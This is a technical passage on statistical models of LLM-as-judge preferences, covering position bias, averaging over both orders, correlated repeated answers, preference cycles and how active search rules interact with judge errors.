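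The table compares a model with a κ of 0.8 to one with a 38% chance of picking the first option regardless of quality. The two models agree when the options are equally good. Each cell gives the better option's chance of winning when it is shown first and when it is shown second.

| Gap | Constant κ of 0.8 | Order effect | Constant 38% chance of picking first | Order effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
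| 0 | 69% / 31% | 38 points | 69% / 31% | 38 points |
| 1 | 86% / 55% | 31 points | 83% / 45% | 38 points |
| 2 | 94% / 77% | 17 points | 93% / 55% | 38 points |
| 4 | 99% / 96% | 3 points | 99% / 61% | 38 points |

In the constant-κ model, the bias is the same in every row. The order effect shrinks because the probability of choosing the better option is already close to 100%, where a fixed shift in log-odds changes it very little.

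An order effect that shrinks as the quality gap grows therefore contradicts the flip model, which allows no order effect, and the pick-first model, which requires the same effect at every gap. The constant-κ model predicts this shrinking effect, so finding that order sways a judge only on close pairs does not by itself show that κ, the bias parameter in the likelihood, depends on the gap. Only a κ that changes with the gap contradicts the constant-κ model. An order effect at any gap contradicts the observation models in ordinary use.

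### Testing whether κ is constant

The constant-κ model also supplies the test. Subtracting its two equations removes the gap, so κ is half the difference in log-odds between the two orders:

$$\kappa = \frac{1}{2}\left[\log\frac{P(\text{A wins}\mid\text{A first})}{P(\text{B wins}\mid\text{A first})} - \log\frac{P(\text{A wins}\mid\text{A second})}{P(\text{B wins}\mid\text{A second})}\right]$$

A researcher can plot this quantity against the quality gap, using pairs with different gaps and measuring each gap independently of the judge. The models predict different curves. The last column is for a judge with a constant κ that also reverses 5% of its answers at random.

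| Gap | Flip model | Pick-first, 38% | Constant κ of 0.8 | Constant κ of 0.8 with 5% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| 2 | 0 | 1.17 | 0.80 | 0.56 |
| 4 | 0 | 2.02 | 0.80 | 0.21 |

A flat line above or below zero supports the constant-κ model, and a line that moves away from zero points to the pick-first model. A line that moves towards zero may mean that κ shrinks as the gap grows, but occasional random errors produce the same pattern. The easiest pairs can help distinguish these two explanations, because a judge that reverses 5% of its answers can never favour an option more than 95% of the time in either order.

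Pooling pairs with different gaps also distorts the result. Suppose κ is 0.8 for every pair, and half the pairs have a gap of 0 and half a gap of 4. Over all pairs, the better option wins 84% of the time when shown first and 64% when shown second, so the formula gives a κ of 0.55 instead of 0.8. A researcher should therefore either apply the test within narrow ranges of the gap or ask the model about each pair many times.

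There is a version that avoids the problem and needs only one answer per order. If the two answers are independent draws, the constant-κ model implies that

$$\frac{P(\text{first place wins both times})}{P(\text{second place wins both times})} = e^{2\kappa}$$

whatever the gap. The utilities cancel. Half the logarithm of the ratio of the two counts therefore estimates κ even for a mixture of easy and hard pairs, and a researcher can check whether it stays the same from the closest pairs to the most lopsided ones.

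GPT-4o's results in the study by Shi and colleagues show why the independence condition matters. Its consistency of 0.76 and fairness of −0.12 on MTBench mean that it favoured the response shown first on 18% of pairs and the one shown second on 6%. Its verdicts hardly varied when repeated, so chance cannot explain the 6%. If the order effect were a constant push towards the first response, such a steady judge would never favour the second. The effect must have favoured the first response on some pairs or tasks and the second on others, which a single constant κ cannot represent.

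### Gaps that do not depend on the verdicts

In *Positional Bias in Binary Question Answering* (2025), Labruna, Gallo and Da San Martino avoid the circularity by fixing the difficulty of each comparison before any judge sees it. They paired the correct answer to each of 7,609 Italian reading-comprehension questions with a plausible wrong one. In the easy condition, the judge also sees the passage that contains the answer. In the harder condition, the judge sees the same two answers without the passage. In the hardest condition, both answers are irrelevant to the question, so neither should be preferred.

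Two further datasets are based on human opinion. WebGPT contains pairs of long answers with different human scores. Winning Arguments contains pairs of similar replies from an online debating forum, only one of which changed the mind of the person who started the thread. Labruna and colleagues left out the original post, so the judge has to pick the more persuasive reply without that context.

When the judges could see the passage, swapping the order of the options changed accuracy by about 2 percentage points or less for four of the five judges and by 9 for Llama-3.1-8B. Without the passage, the change was 15 points for Gemini 1.5 and 37 for Llama. On WebGPT, it was 30 points for Gemini and 47 for Llama. A constant chance of picking the first option cannot produce this variation, so the pick-first model does not fit these judges.

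The next table shows half the difference in log-odds, calculated from the published accuracies. To exclude invalid answers, the calculation assumes that Labruna and colleagues scored them as wrong. Positive values indicate a bias towards the first position.

| Judge | Passage shown | Passage missing | Both answers irrelevant | WebGPT | Winning Arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.55 | +0.66 | +1.82 | +1.08 | −0.77 |
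| Gemma-3-12B | +0.07 | +0.08 | −0.36 | +0.39 | −1.19 |
| Gemini 1.5 | +0.17 | +0.39 | +0.85 | +0.69 | −1.09 |
| Gemini 2 | +0.11 | −0.18 | −0.71 | −0.11 | −0.65 |
| Phi-4 | +0.08 | −0.31 | +0.84 | +0.65 | −1.76 |

The estimates are generally larger for harder comparisons. This alone would not refute a constant κ, because each estimate pools thousands of questions, which shrinks it towards zero. This effect could well be strongest in the easy condition, where a judge is certain about most pairs.

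The changes of sign are stronger evidence that κ varies. A constant positive κ raises the chance of the first option on every pair, so neither pooling nor random flips can reverse the sign of the estimate. Phi-4 slightly favours the first position with the passage and clearly favours the second without it, although the instruction to the judge also changed in that comparison. For Gemma, however, the sign also changes between the two conditions without a passage, where the instruction is worded the same and the judge produced almost no invalid answers.

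A single κ per judge is therefore wrong for at least some of these models, but it is less clear whether the quality gap is the cause. All five judges favour the second reply in Winning Arguments, which Labruna and colleagues tentatively attribute to debates in the training data, where the stronger argument often comes last. That effect would depend on the kind of text and could be present at every gap. The five datasets also differ in several respects at once, so they cannot establish whether the bias grows exponentially with uncertainty, as Labruna and colleagues say it does. The WebGPT data would allow a cleaner test, because every pair has human scores and a researcher could sort the pairs by the difference between them.

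### Judges tested in 2026

Capable models released since then have less position bias on average, but judges still differ widely. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measures how far the first place's share of wins departs from one half when 21 judges see MT-Bench pairs in both orders. The departure is 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. Reasoning models and frontier models have less bias than small, cheap ones, but still have some. A departure of 0.192 corresponds to an average order effect of 38 points. If the constant-κ model holds, the order effect is largest for equally good options, so κ must be at least 0.8 in size for Qwen 3 8B. The value in the worked example is therefore realistic for a small judge.

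Recently released models can still have strong position bias. *BayesJudge* (2026) counts how often three judges picked the same position in both orders on SummEval, a benchmark of machine-written summaries. DeepSeek-V4-Flash picked the first position both times on 38 pairs and the second on 68, GPT-4o-mini on 27 and 273, and Claude Haiku 4.5 on 1 and 794. By the ratio formula, κ is about −0.3 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, −1.2 for GPT-4o-mini and −3.3 for Claude Haiku 4.5. The last estimate depends on the single pair where Claude Haiku 4.5 picked the first position both times, so it shows little more than that the bias is very strong. The paper's own fitted coefficients put the three judges in the same order.

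*The Format is the Filter* (2026) uses verdicts on a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better", coded from +2 to −2. Half the difference between the verdicts in the two orders measures the judge's preference for an option, and half their sum measures its position bias. Of the three judges, a DeepSeek model and a Qwen model have a small bias towards the second position, and their preferences between options track a quality gap measured separately with GPT-4. The third, a Nemotron model, gives verdicts that depend mostly on a bias towards the first position. The same data could show whether position bias changes with the GPT-4 gap. The scale would limit this test at large gaps, though, because a verdict of "much better" cannot become any stronger.

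Some judges come close to the pick-first model with $\lambda$ near 1. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *OSCAR* that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B chose the first answer in more than 99% of verdicts on swapped pairs. Verdicts from such a judge contain almost no information about quality, and changing the observation model cannot add any.

*DIAL* probably has the best data for the κ test. Cai and colleagues collected over 410,000 verdicts from 21 judges, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, on human-labelled pairs presented in both orders. The fitted values of κ differ between judges in size and sign, but the analysis gives one value per judge and does not break it down by quality gap. Until somebody does this, a constant κ is a reasonable first approximation for a judge on one kind of task, but the evidence from Labruna and colleagues is a reason not to apply the same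 value to another kind of task.

### What averaging both orders does

The usual remedy is to present each pair in both orders and average the results. This removes the direction of the bias, so two equally good options each win half the time, and a better option wins more than half. If an optimiser compares all pairs equally often, the averaged results rank the options correctly.

Averaging over the two orders does not restore the Bradley-Terry model, because it averages probabilities while κ acts on log-odds. At a gap of 2 and a κ of 0.8, the better option wins 94% of the time when shown first and 77% when shown second. The mean is 85.6%, which corresponds to a gap of 1.78. Averaging the log-odds, 2.8 and 1.2, would have given exactly 2. The table shows the gap implied by the averaged probabilities. A judge with a κ of 2 picks the first of two equally good options 88% of the time.

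| True gap | After averaging, κ = 0.8 | Share of true gap | After averaging, κ = 2 | Share of true gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.43 | 86% | 0.21 | 43% |
| 1 | 0.87 | 87% | 0.45 | 45% |
| 2 | 1.78 | 89% | 1.05 | 53% |
| 4 | 3.72 | 93% | 2.74 | 68% |

Averaging shrinks small gaps proportionally more than large ones, so the gaps no longer add up. Shrinking every gap by the same proportion would do no harm, because the scale of utility is arbitrary. Suppose A is 2 above B and B is 2 above C. With κ at 0.8, the two averaged gaps are 1.78 each and add up to 3.56, while the averaged results for A against C give 3.72. The corresponding win rates are 97.2% and 97.6%, a negligible difference. With κ at 2, the sum is 2.10 and the averaged results give 2.74, or 89% against 94%. Cai and colleagues prove that if κ is not zero and the judge has compared three options with one another, then except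 in rare coincidences no set of utilities reproduces the averaged probabilities.

A strong position bias can change which option the fit recommends. Suppose P beats a baseline by 3.5, Q beats the same baseline by 2, and R beats Q by 2. R is then the best option, at 4 above the baseline. If the judge sees only these three pairs, the averaged gaps at a κ of 2 place P at 2.27 and R at 2.10, so the fit recommends P. At a κ of 0.8, they place P at 3.23 and R at 3.56, which is the correct order. Random flips have the opposite effect because they shrink large gaps the most.

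Liu and colleagues found this shrinkage in real judges. They assign each judge a sensitivity, which is how much its log-odds change per unit difference in quality. Near equal quality, averaging multiplies the sensitivity by $1 - D^2$, where $D$ is the probability that the judge picks the first of two equally good options minus the probability that it picks the second. When κ is 0.8, $D$ is 0.38 and the multiplier is 0.86. For a judge that picks the first of two equally good options 90% of the time, $D$ is 0.8 and the multiplier is 0.36.

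To check the formula, they estimated each judge's position effect on one set of questions and its sensitivity on another, both with and without the position effect in the sensitivity model. Across 15 judges, the ratios of the two sensitivities closely followed the predicted factor, with a correlation of 0.99 on a log scale. After averaging both orders, the typical judge kept 93% of its sensitivity, but Llama-4-Scout kept only 54%.

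The close match confirms the shrinkage but doesn't show whether κ is constant. Near equal quality, a judge that follows the pick-first model would have a fitted sensitivity of $1-\lambda$ without the position term and $1/(1+\lambda)$ with it. The ratio is $1-\lambda^2$, which equals $1-D^2$ because $\lambda$ is that judge's $D$, so the pick-first model predicts the same shrinkage as a constant κ.

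### Better uses of the second answer

Randomising the display order and asking once takes half as many queries as asking in both orders, and in the long run it leads to the same averaged probabilities and the same shrinkage. Leaving the order unbalanced is worse, because the bias then favours particular options. If a program always lists the best setting so far first, that setting gets a bonus of κ in every comparison, and a new setting must be better by more than κ to win most of the time.

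When the two orders disagree, many researchers record a tie. Counting half a win for each side is arithmetically the same as averaging, so it has the same flaw. Discarding the inconsistent pairs works better than its reputation suggests. The odds that A wins both times, against B winning both times, are the product of the odds in the two orders:

$$e^{\text{gap}+\kappa}\cdot e^{\text{gap}-\kappa} = e^{2\,\text{gap}}$$

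κ has disappeared, even if it differs from pair to pair. What remains is an exact Bradley-Terry model with all gaps doubled, and halving the fitted utilities corrects that. Shi and colleagues object that discarding inconsistent pairs leaves the underlying problem unsolved and makes the data sparse. The second objection is fair. Between equally good options, only 43% of pairs survive at a κ of 0.8 and 21% at a κ of 2, and an optimiser tends to ask about close pairs. The result also depends on the two answers being independent draws, which is doubtful for a judge as repetitive as GPT-4o.

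The remaining possibility is to keep every answer and include κ in the observation model, as *DIAL* and *OSCAR* both do. This adds one parameter per judge. Asking about some pairs in both orders is enough to estimate it, provided that a chain of comparisons connects all the options. Cai and colleagues show that asking in both orders is not always necessary. If a judge compares three options, once per pair and in any order, the utility differences cancel when added around the cycle, leaving only κ, though this assumes that κ is constant.

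Liu and colleagues modelled position and reduced prediction error (log loss) on new questions by 14% to 23% across four datasets. On MT-Bench, their fit without a position term ranked Claude v1 above GPT-4. With the term, GPT-4 ranked above Claude v1, which agreed with 1,689 human votes.

A model with a single κ per judge seems able to handle some variation between pairs. Cai and colleagues ran a simulation in which κ varied at random from pair to pair, with a standard deviation of up to 1, while the model assumed one value per judge. The rank correlation between the estimated and true order fell from 0.98 to 0.93. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show how well the model would work if κ depended on the quality gap, because the simulated variation was unrelated to the gap and the method also used 800 simulated human answers.

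All of this requires a record of which option the judge saw first. Programs usually store only the winner and loser of each comparison, so they cannot estimate κ afterwards.

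## Are repeated answers independent, and do they fit one utility?

Suppose an optimiser shows a judge the same two photo settings ten times, in the same order, and the judge picks A every time. The standard likelihood treats these answers as ten independent pieces of evidence. The table continues the photo-filter probit example from the first section.

| Identical answers for A | Estimated gap | Standard deviation of the gap | Probability that A has the higher utility |
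|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.88 | 69% |
| 5 | 1.21 | 0.70 | 96% |
| 10 | 1.64 | 0.62 | 99.6% |

If the judge would always repeat its first answer, the other nine answers add no information, and the top row is correct. If that first answer was wrong, an optimiser that treats all ten as independent counts the same mistake ten times and assigns the wrong preference a probability close to one.

Identical answers can still be independent if, once the utilities are known, one answer does not help predict the next. This condition fails if the judge misreads the same detail of a pair on every repeat. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) models such an effect by making a judge's log-odds depend on a preference shared by all judges, the judge's own leaning, the prompt, and a residual term specific to that judge, item and prompt. Ordinary preference models have no residual term, so effects specific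 to one pair end up in their utility estimates.

Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, measured how much repeated answers are worth. Seven open-weight models judged whether a response agreed with a reference answer, ten times per item at a temperature of 0.7. (Temperature controls how randomly a language model picks its words.) With three versions of the prompt, this gave 52,500 judgements. If $\rho$ is the correlation between two answers about the same item, then $n$ answers are worth

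$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. On the half of the data with equal numbers of right and wrong responses, $\rho$ ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, so ten answers were worth between 1.07 and 1.81. More repeats hardly help, because $n_{\text{eff}}$ can never exceed $1/\rho$. For Qwen3-8B, with a $\rho$ of 0.71, ten answers are worth 1.35 and infinitely many are worth 1.41.

Zhang and Martinez also fitted a standard model that assumes independence, without using the human labels. It underestimated the judge's combined error rate in all 42 settings because it treated unanimous verdicts as accurate. The verdicts were "correct" or "incorrect" rather than choices between two options, so the exact correlations may not carry over to preference-based optimisation.

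### Sampling, wording and people

Asking a judge again with the same prompt measures only the randomness of its sampling, which is often small. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) ran 12 models five times at temperature 0 with three prompts, and agreement between runs never fell below 95.5%. At temperature 1, GPT-4o-mini changed 8% of its verdicts in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*

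Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, asked GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini to compare 29 pairs of good answers 50 times each. At temperature 1, about 14% of verdicts differed from the majority verdict on the same pair. This disagreement was concentrated in a few pairs. For each judge, eight pairs had a disagreement rate above 20%, while the median was 4% for one judge and 6% for the other. At temperature 0, the two judges' average rates fell to 3% and 8%. Yagubyan attributes the remaining disagreement to randomness in the provider's system, but the display order also varied at random between trials, so some of it may be position bias.

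Repeating a prompt is a poor check on validity, because changing its wording can affect the result more than repeating it does. In a small test on ten of these pairs, Yagubyan tried a second prompt with the same meaning, and the majority winner changed in 5 of 20 cases. Each majority came from 20 repeats, so a researcher who used only one prompt could have found a stable winner without learning that it depended on the wording.

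*LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a pre-registered study of essay scoring, supports this. The temperature setting accounted for between 38% and 100% of the variance between repeats, but changing it hardly affected a judge's average severity. The paper concludes that repeating the scoring makes the estimate more precise but leaves it biased.

Variation between people can be part of the preferences being estimated. If a third of users prefer B, a utility for the whole population should reflect that. But a judge that picks B in a third of its runs may do so only because of its sampling temperature.

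### How consistency inflates the utility scale

Temperature can also change the scale of the learned utility. If the judge's verdict is a single token, sampling at temperature $T$ divides its log-odds by $T$. Halving the temperature therefore doubles every utility difference in a Bradley-Terry fit, even though the judge's preferences have not changed.

At temperature 0, the judge always picks its favourite, however slight the preference. The Bradley-Terry model gives ten unanimous answers a probability of $1/(1+e^{-\text{gap}})^{10}$, which keeps rising as the utility gap grows, so the maximum-likelihood estimate of the gap diverges. The same happens with many options if the judge's answers never contradict a single ranking, because doubling all the utilities that follow this ranking makes the answers more probable. Statisticians call such data perfectly separated.

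A prior stops the divergence, but the estimate then depends heavily on the prior's width and on the number of repeats.

| Unanimous answers | Estimated gap, prior standard deviation 1 | Estimated gap, prior standard deviation 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 1.56 |
| 10 | 1.63 | 3.28 |
| 100 | 3.36 | 5.16 |

*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) describes a related problem with direct preference optimisation, which tends to overfit when preferences are deterministic. A variant called identity preference optimisation uses a squared loss with a fixed target gap instead, so unanimous labels do not push the gap towards infinity.

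Multiplying every utility by the same positive factor does not change the ranking, but an inflated scale matters when one fit combines answers from several oracles. If the fit assumes the same noise scale for a near-deterministic judge and a hesitant person, the judge's answers imply larger utility gaps and can outweigh the person's.

Some recent models therefore estimate how sharply each judge discriminates. *Who can we trust?* (2026) adds one such parameter per judge to the Bradley-Terry model. On SummEval, the parameter had a correlation of 0.72 with the judge's agreement with human rankings, and sharper judges produced fewer preference cycles. This is useful when no human labels are available, but a sharp judge is not necessarily accurate. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (2026) warns that its similar parameter measures discrimination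 relative to the ranking the model has learned. If most judges on a panel prefer elaborate answers, the one that does so most consistently could get the most weight.

### Exploration and stopping

Suppose the optimiser stops once the probability that the leading setting is better than its rival reaches 95%. In the example at the start of this section, five identical answers are enough if the optimiser treats them as independent. If it accounted for their dependence, the probability would be 69% and the session would continue.

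Search rules that favour uncertain settings are affected in the same way. Repeats reduce the uncertainty about A and B, and the Gaussian process also reduces it somewhat for similar settings. If the judge wrongly rejects a setting early on, the optimiser may treat the whole region around it as well understood and not return to it.

Whether a judge gives fresh answers can also affect how search rules compare. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* first tested its rule on stored verdicts, one for each ordering of each pair. With Llama-3.1-8B and 120 comparisons, the rule recovered 81% of the top five, compared with 72% for Thompson sampling, which draws a plausible set of utilities at random and uses it to choose a pair. In a second test, the judge drew a new verdict at every query and the optimiser could repeat pairs. The rule still had the higher average, but its lead was no longer statistically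 significant at any budget. A deterministic rule can keep choosing the same pair until the next refit, while Thompson sampling's random draws vary its choices.

### Preference cycles

Even independent answers may not fit any utility. If a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, a utility would have to satisfy $u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A)$, which is impossible.

Suppose the judge makes each of these three choices 80% of the time. If the data cover all three pairs equally, the best Bradley-Terry fit gives A, B and C the same utility and predicts 50% for every pair, as if the judge were indifferent rather than strongly circular in its preferences. If the optimiser compares only A with B and B with C, the fit places A's utility 2.8 above C's, although the judge prefers C to A 80% of the time. The recommendation therefore depends on which pairs the optimiser asked about.

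If an oracle compares each pair of three options once and its answers form a cycle, that is weak evidence of circular preferences, because random errors also produce cycles. When the options are equally good and the oracle chooses between each pair independently and with equal probability, two of the eight possible outcomes are cycles, a rate of 25%. The rate is still 13% under a Bradley-Terry model with the three utilities spaced 1 apart.

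In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) looked for preference cycles on AlpacaEval, a set of 805 instructions for testing chatbots. The judges, GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo, compared three models' responses to each instruction at temperature 0. The researchers recorded the probabilities that the judge assigned to the two possible verdicts, rather than only the winner. They ran each comparison twice in each order, averaged the results, and counted an average between 47.5% and 52.5% as a tie.

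The table shows the share of instructions with non-transitive preferences. The strict columns come from an analysis without the tie band, where practically only full cycles count as non-transitive.

| Models compared | GPT-4-Turbo | GPT-4-Turbo, strict | GPT-3.5-Turbo | GPT-3.5-Turbo, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear gaps between all three | 4.0% | 0.2% | 21.4% | 1.1% |
| One clearly better, two close | 6.0% | 1.2% | 22.5% | 0.2% |
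| Two close, one clearly worse | 4.0% | 1.0% | 22.9% | 1.9% |
| All three close | 8.5% | 2.9% | 20.9% | 2.0% |

GPT-4-Turbo has more cycles when the models it compares are close, and Xu and colleagues report similar trends for other judges and datasets. But the much higher figures for GPT-3.5-Turbo depend almost entirely on ties. The broader definition includes cases where A ties with B and B ties with C, but A beats C. A judge with a single consistent utility can produce this pattern.

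Suppose A's utility is 1 above B's, B's is 1 above C's, and the judge adds a κ of 4 to whichever option comes first. After averaging both orders, A beats B 52.0% of the time and B beats C equally often, so both count as ties. A beats C 55.8% of the time, which counts as a win. The three results are "non-transitive", although a model that includes κ fits them exactly with these utilities. GPT-3.5-Turbo is a plausible case, because position bias affected at least one comparison on over 96% of instructions.

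Position bias can also create full cycles if each pair appears in only one order. With three equally good options and a κ of 0.8, the judge picks whichever option appears first 69% of the time. If A appears before B, B before C and C before A, the chance of a cycle is 36%, compared with 25% without position bias. A judge that always picks the first option would produce a cycle every time. But if A appears first in both of its comparisons and B appears before C, the same judge always ranks A above B above C, so checking for cycles would not reveal the bias.

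Xu and colleagues conclude that position bias only partly explains the cycles, since some remain where the judge prefers the same response in both orders. But in the test with three close models, the evidence for this is weak. GPT-4-Turbo was consistent on 217 instructions, and only one of these was non-transitive, compared with 67 of the 588 inconsistent ones. The two groups are also hard to compare, because a judge is more often consistent when one response is clearly better, and such instructions produce fewer cycles anyway.

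Less position bias does not guarantee fewer cycles. Asking GPT-4-Turbo to reason before answering raised the number of consistent instructions from 217 to 301, but strict cycles also rose, from 23 to 47. Sampling noise does not seem to be the main cause of cycles. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), the judgments of two Qwen3 models failed to fit a consistent ranking about equally often at temperatures from 0.1 to 0.9.

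### Are people any different?

Raheja and Pochhi write that human preferences also form cycles, when different attributes dominate different comparisons. They give no measurements, but a simple example shows how this could happen. Suppose a user picks the brighter of two pictures, or the one with more contrast if they look equally bright. B is slightly brighter than A, and C is slightly brighter than B, but contrast falls from A to B to C. She can't see the small steps in brightness, so she picks A over B and B over C. But she can see the difference in brightness between A and C, so she picks C over A.

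A group's preferences can form a cycle even if no member's do. If three users rank the options A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. An optimiser that pools their answers has the same problem as one that relies on a single judge with circular preferences.

People's repeated answers are not independent either. Someone who sees the same pair again may remember her earlier choice or misunderstand the question in the same way. People's answers can also contain cycles.

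These studies do not show whether people and judges differ in how often they produce cycles or why. None of them gave both groups the same sets of three options, in both orders and with repeats, which this comparison would require. Yagubyan's human figures come from other papers and mostly measure agreement between people, such as 81% on MT-Bench, so they can't be compared with one judge's consistency over time.

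People and language-model judges differ more clearly in how the optimiser should treat a stable quirk. If the optimiser serves one person who always prefers warm colours, it should learn that preference as part of her utility. A judge's preference for warm colours is an error unless she shares it. When the optimiser serves a population, each additional person also adds a new view, while another run of the judge mostly repeats the same one.

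### Remedies and their limits

The simplest remedy is to treat all answers about one pair as a cluster and multiply their log-likelihood by $n_{\text{eff}}/n$. With a $\rho$ of 0.8, ten identical answers count as 1.22 independent answers. The example at the start then gives a gap of 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.86, close to the result for one answer. This correction requires an estimate of $\rho$, which varies between judges and tasks. It is often better to ask once and use the other nine queries for new pairs or different wordings.

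Zhang and Martinez estimate $\rho$ together with the error rates by letting each item have its own probability of a positive verdict. On the balanced data, their 95% intervals for the false acceptance rate contained the value from human labels in 90% of settings, while the intervals from the model that assumes independence never did. But the method generally needs at least five answers per item and works worst for the most repetitive judges. In a simulation with a $\rho$ of 0.9 and ten answers per item, the 95% intervals for the combined error rate contained the true value only 36% of the time.

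Cluster-robust standard errors, often called sandwich errors, do not need an estimate of $\rho$. The covariance of the estimates becomes

$$V = H^{-1}\Big(\sum_g s_g s_g^{\top}\Big)H^{-1}$$

where $H$ is the curvature of the negative log-likelihood, and $s_g$ adds up the gradients of the log-likelihood for all answers in cluster $g$. If an analyst copies every answer in a dataset ten times, the ordinary standard errors shrink by a factor of $\sqrt{10}$. The clustered ones stay the same, because the copies increase each $s_g$ and $H$ by the same factor.

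The formula corrects the uncertainty but not the estimate, so a biased judge still gives a biased utility. It also needs many clusters, and a session with thirty pairs has few, especially because the pairs share options. *JudgeSense* (2026), a study of judges' sensitivity to prompts, also has few clusters. Its 25 models come from only eight vendors, and models from the same vendor share training data and methods. The paper therefore clusters by vendor and uses a wider reference distribution suited to eight clusters. It also retracts a claim from its earlier version that was based on three judges from a single vendor.

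Several judges help less than the same number of independent judges would, because they share some errors. The ten open-weight judges in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) gave about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones, even when unanimous. Differences in model family, prompt style or training seed did not remove the shared errors.

Soft labels remove the need for repeats. The analyst reads the probability of each verdict from the model's output and counts it as a fractional win, so a probability of 99% gives a gap of 4.6 instead of infinity. In a tournament between 20 models, Xu and colleagues found that replacing hard labels with soft ones raised the rank correlation with human votes only from 84.4% to 85.4%. The probabilities still describe the judge's preferences rather than people's. If the judge writes out its reasoning first, the probability of the final verdict depends on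 that one chain of reasoning and may understate how much the answer would vary across repeats.

Real cycles require a model that allows them. Nash learning, which Raheja and Pochhi describe, finds a mixture of options that wins at least half of its comparisons against any alternative. In the 80% cycle, that is an equal mixture of A, B and C. Such a mixture could suit a chatbot that gives many different answers, but not someone who wants a single setting for her pictures. The recommendation rule of González and colleagues picks the setting with the highest average chance of winning. It still gives an answer when preferences form a cycle, but the answer depends on which rivals are included in the average. Both approaches need balanced display orders, because position bias can otherwise look like circular preferences in a model that allows cycles.

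## Does active search make the bias worse?

An optimiser selects which pairs the judge compares, so it also affects which of the judge's errors enter the data. This can make a biased judge more harmful in two ways. First, as the search approaches good settings, the candidates become similar in quality, and a small bias is enough to decide the judge's answer. Second, some search rules deliberately select close pairs because they treat unpredictable answers as informative. Even so, in a large test on recorded verdicts, most active rules did better than random selection.

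### Close candidates

Suppose people's utility for a brightness slider is $-4x^2$ in log-odds, so the best setting is $x = 0$. The judge is biased towards brighter pictures and adds $x$ to this utility. The table compares the best setting with one that is brighter by $x$.

| Distance $x$ | Human gap | Judge's bonus for the brighter setting | Person picks the best | Judge picks the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
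| 1 | 4 | 1 | 98% | 95% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 73% | 62% |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 56% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.1 | 51% | 49% |

Halving the distance halves the judge's bonus but divides the gap in human utility by four, because a smooth utility function is flat around its peak. The judge therefore gets most of the early, distant comparisons right but slightly more than half of the late ones wrong.

These late errors also do little harm, because the judge's favourite setting, $x = 0.125$, is only 0.06 log-odds worse for people than the true best setting. The loss is larger when people care less about brightness. If their utility is $-0.5x^2$, the judge's favourite moves to $x = 1$, which is 0.5 log-odds worse, and people would pick the true best setting over it 62% of the time.

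In this example, active search doesn't change the utility that the optimiser eventually learns, which is $-4x^2 + x$ as long as the pairs it asks about cover the slider. The choice of pairs does change the final result when the model cannot represent the judge, for example when the judge has a position bias and the model has no term for display order. For a judge with a first-place bonus κ of 0.8, swapping the order changes the win probability by an average of 22 percentage points over pairs with gaps of 0, 1, 2 and 4. Once only the pairs with gaps of 0 and 1 remain, the average rises to 34 points.

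### Which rules look for near-ties?

Search rules differ a lot in how strongly they favour close pairs. *Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) compares several rules for choosing which pairs of chatbot answers to label, and *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) tests another group. The table covers the main ones and EUBO, a rule from preferential Bayesian optimisation.

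| Rule | Pair it selects | Does it favour near-ties? |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy sampling | Predicted win probability closest to 50% | Always |
| InfoMax | Widest confidence interval for the win probability | Yes, among equally uncertain pairs |
| Information gain | Answer that should reveal most about the utility | Only while the gap is uncertain |
| EUBO | Highest expected utility of the better option | Increasingly, as the search converges |
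| Double Thompson sampling | The best options in two random draws of the utility | Increasingly, as the search converges |
| MaxMinLCB | A strong option and its most threatening rival | Increasingly, as the search converges |
| D-optimal design | Very different features and an unpredictable answer | Partly |
| Maxdiff, DRTS, DeltaUCB | Large predicted or plausible gap | No |

Entropy sampling gives the same score to a pair of settings that the model knows to be equal and a pair whose gap it doesn't know. Information gain separates these cases. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) defines it as the mutual information between the answer and the parameters of the utility, which is the expected fall in uncertainty about those parameters. If the gap is certainly zero, the information gain is zero. If the gap is equally likely to be +2 or −2, the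 predicted win probability is still 50%, but the information gain is 0.47 bits. This calculation assumes that the answer depends on the utility. If display order decides the answer instead, the optimiser uses a question to measure the judge's bias and records the result as utility.

EUBO also favours near-ties, but for a different reason, because a second option raises the expected maximum utility only if it has a real chance of being the better one. An option with the same estimated utility as the best one adds 0.40 standard deviations of the difference between them, while an option one standard deviation behind adds 0.08. Astudillo, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *qEUBO*, proved that this rule is optimal one step ahead when answers contain no noise, and within a constant of optimal when they do. They measure success by the utility of whoever answers, so when a judge answers, the guarantee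 is about finding the setting the judge likes best. Kobalczyk and colleagues use EUBO in LILO, where a language model writes the labels.

D-optimal design multiplies the squared difference in features by $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the predicted win probability. With one feature, the product is largest at a gap of 2.4 log-odds, where the better option wins 92% of the time, so the rule avoids near-ties. With several features, it can also select two options that have very different features but the same predicted utility. If the judge is biased towards one of those features, that bias could easily decide the comparison.

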